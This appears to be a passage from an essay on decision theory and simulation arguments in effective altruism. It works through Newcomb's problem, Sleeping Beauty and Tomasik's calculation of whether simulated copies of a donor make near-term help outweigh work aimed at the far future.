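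Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act whose own effects are best. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever they contain, so you should take both. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the highest expected value given that you choose it. People who take only the opaque box can expect $1 million and people who take both can expect $1,000, so you should take only the opaque box. Under updateless decision theory, you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned anything about your own position. In advance, you would want to be someone who takes only the opaque box.

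A donor who uses causal decision theory counts only what her own gift causes. A donor who uses evidential decision theory also counts her copies' gifts, because her decision to give is evidence that they give too. An updateless donor chooses one policy for herself and all her copies.

The philosopher David Lewis objected that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, which means choosing acts that would be good to hear about even if they cause nothing good. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that the theory is flawed but don't think Newcomb's problem shows that it is. They point out that other theories, such as functional decision theory, also recommend taking only the opaque box. So someone can have a reason to count her copies' choices without accepting evidential decision theory.

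Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks only what copies of you should do, not how likely you are to be one copy rather than another. In his main example, experimenters put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, make her forget that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they offer to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

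She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will buy every time or never. If the coupon costs x pounds, always buying loses her x after heads and gains her 2(1 − x) after tails. The expected value of always buying is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, or 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy the coupon if it costs less than about 67p.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this to agents who aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, for example that they will choose alike. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent who follows the theory accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected value using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, without adjusting them for how many observers each world contains. Armstrong regards this as updateless decision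 theory applied to problems about copies. He claims following it brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory.

### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik applies this reasoning to the choice between near-term help and direct work. His example of near-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His example of direct work is spreading the idea that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong because of the suffering they would contain. He pretends that each intervention affects only the period it is aimed at.

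His calculation uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the average amount of experience in the future of a civilisation that is about to colonise space.
- F is the share of that future experience that takes place in simulations of planets at our stage, with most of their people and animals simulated in detail.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, for example because future experience may be more intense.
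- D is a discount for how much harder it is to help in the far future.

He assumes that simulations of our period are short, so direct work matters only outside them, while near-term help does good both inside and outside them. For an unsimulated person, the good done by direct work is proportional to N × T × D, and the good done by near-term help is proportional to E.

For every unsimulated Earth, future civilisations spend N × F of experience on simulated Earths. If all the copies give near-term help, they therefore do good proportional to E + N × F. Dividing the value of direct work by this gives

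(N × T × D) / (E + N × F) = (T × D) / (E/N + F).

If there were no simulations, F would be zero and the advantage of direct work would grow in proportion to the size of the future. With simulations, the advantage cannot exceed T × D / F, because doubling the size of the future doubles both what direct work could affect and the number of simulated people who receive near-term help.

Tomasik suggests 10,000 for T, because perhaps 0.01% of future experience will be 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets D at 1 in 1,000, discounting by a factor of ten because it is hard to know whether an act will help or harm the far future, and by a factor of a hundred because later generations may undo it. He adds that preventing extinction may need a smaller discount, because later people are less likely to reverse it. He sets F at 1 in a million. The table shows how the advantage of direct work depends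 on the size of the future, given these values.

| Future experience, as a multiple of E | Advantage of direct work without simulations | Advantage of direct work with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 9.99 million |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10 million |

The limit resembles the effect of the leverage penalty, but Tomasik derives it from an assumption about simulations rather than from a special prior. On his figures, direct work still looks about 10 million times better. He thinks other reasonable figures could reverse the ranking, and he favours a mix of near-term help, direct work and research on the question.

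The ranking reverses only if F is larger than T × D. Tomasik's figures make T × D equal to 10, and F can't be more than 1 because it is a share. Direct work would therefore be at least ten times better even if civilisations spent all their computing power on simulating our period. Near-term help wins only if T or D is much lower than he supposes. For example, if future experience matters no more than ours and the discount is 1 in 10 million, near-term help is ten times better when F is 1 in a million.

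The limit also requires F to stay the same as the future grows. Historians with a million times as much computing power might not want a million times as many simulations of the twenty-first century. Tomasik accepts that F could be extremely small for this reason. He guesses that it wouldn't fall below about 10^-15 or 10^-20, since a few civilisations might value simulations of the past for their own sake. But if F is 10^-15, direct work could still be 10^16 times better on his other figures.

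### When we don't know how many copies there are

Tomasik also does the calculation for a donor who uses causal decision theory and the self-sampling assumption, and gets the same ratio. If there are K simulated Earths for every unsimulated one, this donor has a 1 in K + 1 chance of being unsimulated, so she divides the value of direct work by K + 1. A donor who counts all her copies instead multiplies the value of near-term help by K + 1. Tomasik also finds the same ratio when simulated people think differently from unsimulated people but can't tell which they are, and calls the result fairly robust.

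But the two methods agree only if we know K. They can give very different results if we are unsure whether any simulations exist.

Suppose an unsimulated donor can either do direct work worth V or give near-term help worth s, where V is a million times s. Each simulated copy of her can only give near-term help worth s. There is a 50% chance that she has a billion simulated copies and a 50% chance that she has none.

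Under self-sampling, she is certainly unsimulated in the world without copies and has about a one in a billion chance of being unsimulated in the world with copies, so her overall chance of being unsimulated is about 50%. If she counts only the effects of her own act, direct work is worth about 500,000s to her, and near-term help is worth s.

If she counts what all her copies do, a policy of direct work is worth V, or 1,000,000s, in either world, because each contains one unsimulated donor. A policy of near-term help is worth s in one world and about a billion s in the other. The average is about 500,000,000s, so near-term help is now 500 times better.

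The causal donor's calculation matches a defence of direct work that Tomasik has heard. People who give this defence argue that we might not be in a simulation, in which case direct work could have an astronomical effect and near-term help could not, so direct work has the higher expected value. Tomasik replies that near-term help also has an astronomical expected effect once we count all the copies who give it. This reply works against a donor who accepts that she should count the copies, but a donor who counts only her own act can reject it if she also uses self-sampling.

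She can't reject it if she uses the self-indication assumption. That assumption gives the world with a billion copies about a billion times as much weight as the other world, so her chance of being unsimulated falls to about 2 in a billion. Direct work is then worth 0.002s to her and near-term help is worth s, so near-term help is again 500 times better, even though she has counted only her own act.

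The two ratios are exactly equal. A donor who uses self-indication and causal reasoning in effect takes the total good that all the copies do and divides it by the expected number of donors, about 500 million. Dividing the value of both options by the same number can't change which is better. Armstrong notes more generally that an evidential reasoner who uses self-sampling usually makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses self-indication. This holds here if the self-sampling donor compares herself only with donors in her own situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* similarly treats self-indication and anthropic decision theory as leading to the same practical conclusion for a total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

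Cooper and colleagues study how far this agreement extends. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating you, and you are 50% confident that you are the simulation, your choice has a 50% chance of *causing* the predictor to fill the opaque box. Taking only that box gains $1 million if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are not, an average gain of $499,500. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, as its rivals do.

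Cooper and colleagues cite a proof by Piccione and Rubinstein that, if other agents' choices depend on yours only because they are exact copies of you, causal reasoning can always support the policy that looked best in advance. The proof uses a rule called thirding, which counts every copy in every possible world and here gives the same result as self-indication. But causal reasoning may also support worse policies. Suppose two copies can save someone only if both press a button, and pressing it does a little harm. If each expects the other not to press it, neither has a causal reason to. The donors in the example avoid this problem because the good each does simply adds to the rest.

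So rejecting evidential decision theory isn't enough to avoid Tomasik's conclusion. MacAskill and Carlsmith both accept the self-indication assumption, so even if they reason causally, they should rank the options the same way as someone who counts all the copies.

### Counting the copies twice

A donor who both uses self-indication and counts her copies' choices gives the number of copies too much weight, because that number raises both her credence in the world with many copies and the value of near-term help in that world. In the example above, this only doubles the advantage of near-term help, but in other cases it can reverse the ranking. In the last column of the table, the initial chance of a billion copies is one in a million rather than one half.

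| What the donor counts | Assumption | Better option if the chance of copies is one half | Better option if the chance of copies is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own act | Self-sampling | Direct work, 500,000 times | Direct work, 1 million times |
| Her own act | Self-indication | Near-term help, 500 times | Direct work, 1,000 times |
| All copies' acts | Self-sampling | Near-term help, 500 times | Direct work, 1,000 times |
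| All copies' acts | Self-indication | Near-term help, 1,000 times | Near-term help, 1,000 times |

Sleeping Beauty can make the same mistake. Under self-indication, she is two-thirds confident of tails when she wakes. If she also counts the coupon twice after tails, she calculates the expected value of buying it at price x as ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x, and she will pay up to 80p. At that price she loses 80p after heads and gains 40p in total after tails, so she loses 20p per toss on average.

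A pair of bets can even guarantee that Beauty loses money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives an example, using a set-up from Briggs. On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can accept another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. The first bet is favourable whichever adjustments she makes. When she wakes, she should refuse the second if she makes only one of the two adjustments, but if she makes both, she accepts it because its expected value is about $1.67.

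DiGiovanni still thinks it is defensible to combine the two adjustments. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bets, so nobody can exploit her. If she wakes without having committed herself, she has to act on what she now believes, and he sees no reason why she should judge the bet as she would have on Sunday. He also argues that our beliefs about how many people exist shouldn't depend on which decision theory we hold or on whether we are selfish, so someone with independent reasons to accept self-indication shouldn't abandon it just because she adopts evidential decision theory.

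He is probably right that beliefs shouldn't depend on values in this way. But a donor can accept this without counting the copies twice. She can form her beliefs about the world by self-indication and still choose the policy that does the most good by the probabilities she started with. DiGiovanni himself advises Beauty on Sunday to commit to such a policy. A donor who wants to do the most good seems to have the same reason to follow it, even if she has never made a commitment, and in the last column of the table that means choosing direct work.

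The example also assumes that the donor wants to maximise the total amount of good. Armstrong shows that if Beauty cares about the *average* gain of her copies, she should pay only 50p for the coupon, because two copies who each gain 20p are no better off on average than one who does. Similarly, a donor who cares about average wellbeing would not value near-term help more because a billion copies also give it, if each copy lives among a whole simulated population, since the extra help is spread over proportionally more people.

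### How much the assumptions can weaken the argument

In the example with equal odds, near-term help is 500 times better when we count all the copies. It would become the worse option if the copies' gifts did less than 1/500 of the good we assumed.

They might do less good because the copies don't always choose as the donor does. Tomasik defines a copy as any physical structure whose high-level decisions mirror yours. It can have different surroundings, and its simulated neurons can differ slightly from your real ones as long as this doesn't change its choices. But DiGiovanni warns that people with the same evidence may still act differently.

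An imperfect match only weakens the effect, though. Cooper and colleagues imagine a woman whose medication makes her choose at random 20% of the time and otherwise doesn't affect her reasoning. If each simulated donor followed the original in this way, we could count each donor as 80% of a copy. In the example, near-term help would still be better unless the simulated donors followed the original less than 0.2% of the time.

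The people the copies help may also not be conscious. Saad expects more large simulations without conscious minds than with them, even in futures where simulated conscious minds outnumber humans. Consciousness matters here for the recipients but not for the simulated donor, whose choice only has to match the original's. If only 1% of the copies' gifts reach anyone conscious, near-term help is still five times as good as direct work. If, in addition, only 10% of the copies choose as the original does, direct work is twice as good.

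Tomasik replies that anyone who doubts that simulated people matter should also care less about the far future, since most minds in a very large future would probably be digital. This is a fair reply to people who base the value of direct work on huge numbers of digital minds. It is weaker against someone who hopes that biological people will live on Earth for another billion years, because doubts about simulated experience reduce the value of the copies' gifts but not the value of that future.

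Another objection is that many identical experiences may not matter much more than one. Simulated people who receive the same help in the same circumstances would have nearly the same experiences, whereas a long future would contain more variety. Tomasik finds it intuitively wrong to discount duplicates. He also cites Bostrom's argument that every possible experience probably occurs somewhere in an infinite universe, so if duplicates didn't count, nothing we did to cause or prevent suffering would matter.

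The assumption that simulations are short seems safer, given the limits on computing power. Tomasik gives the example of two simulations, each a fifth as large as the unsimulated future. If we could influence them in the same way, they would raise the value of direct work by only 40%. Short simulations raise a different problem for his own kind of near-term help. If reducing wildlife by 10% means each simulation needs 10% less computing power, the simulators might run about 10% more of them, leaving almost as much animal suffering as before.

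The weakest assumption is the number of copies. Tomasik gets his value for F by guessing that 1 in 10,000 units of future experience will go to simulations of the past, and that 1% of those will cover a period like ours. He says the share of computing power that goes to simulations like these could be close to 100% or below 10^-15.

The billion copies in the example are just as much a guess, and they also make its value for V hard to justify. A civilisation that simulates a billion Earths in detail must have a future at least a billion times as large as the period it simulates. If direct work in such a world is worth only a million times as much as near-term help, it must be at least a thousand times less effective for each unit of experience it aims to improve. That could be true, because the far future is hard to predict. But with Tomasik's own values for T and D, V would be at least 10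 billion s, and direct work would be at least 20 times better than near-term help even when we count every copy.

A donor therefore can't use the argument to decide which option is better until she has estimated how well direct work succeeds. The argument does show that she can't decide based on the size of the future alone, at least if the number of simulations is likely to grow with it.

### Copies at real pivotal times

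Some of the people who decide the same way as the donor may be unsimulated and living at real pivotal times, perhaps on distant planets. If she gives up direct work because she is probably simulated, they will give it up too, even though it would have worked for them.

Suppose we add such people to the example, so that the world with a billion simulated copies also contains 10,000 unsimulated donors, instead of one, who can each do direct work worth V. A policy of direct work is then worth about 5 billion s on average, ten times the 500 million s from near-term help, although about 99.999% of the donors in that world are simulated and would achieve nothing by direct work. The two policies would be equally good with about 1,000 unsimulated donors, or one for every million simulated donors.

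Counting everyone who decides alike can therefore support acting as though one had influence, if the extra good that direct work does over near-term help at a real pivotal time outweighs the good that all the simulated donors could have done with near-term help. If V is a million s, a thousand simulated copies for every unsimulated one would be far too few to make near-term help better.

A participant in the discussion of *Is Our Universe A Newcomb’s Paradox Simulation?* thinks it would be extreme to claim that no civilisation would pursue the long-run future on the off chance that it is unsimulated, and equally extreme to ignore the possibility of being simulated. If everyone who might be simulated stopped doing direct work, there might also be fewer simulations, because the simulators would have to be descendants of people who survived their own pivotal time. But this effect could be modest.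 If giving up direct work raised the risk of extinction from 20% to 40%, the chance of having such descendants would fall from 80% to 60%, and the expected number of simulations would fall by a quarter, which is far too little to cancel a 500-fold advantage.

Correlated choices also affect whether a donor should ignore very small probabilities. The 100,000 donors who followed Borel's threshold each ignored a chance that was too small to count alone but large enough to count when combined with the others. If they all decide alike, each can treat her decision as a decision for the whole group. This gives her a more principled way to group acts than adding up whichever gifts she likes. But she can include only donors whose choices are correlated with hers, and people who give to the same cause often have different reasons.
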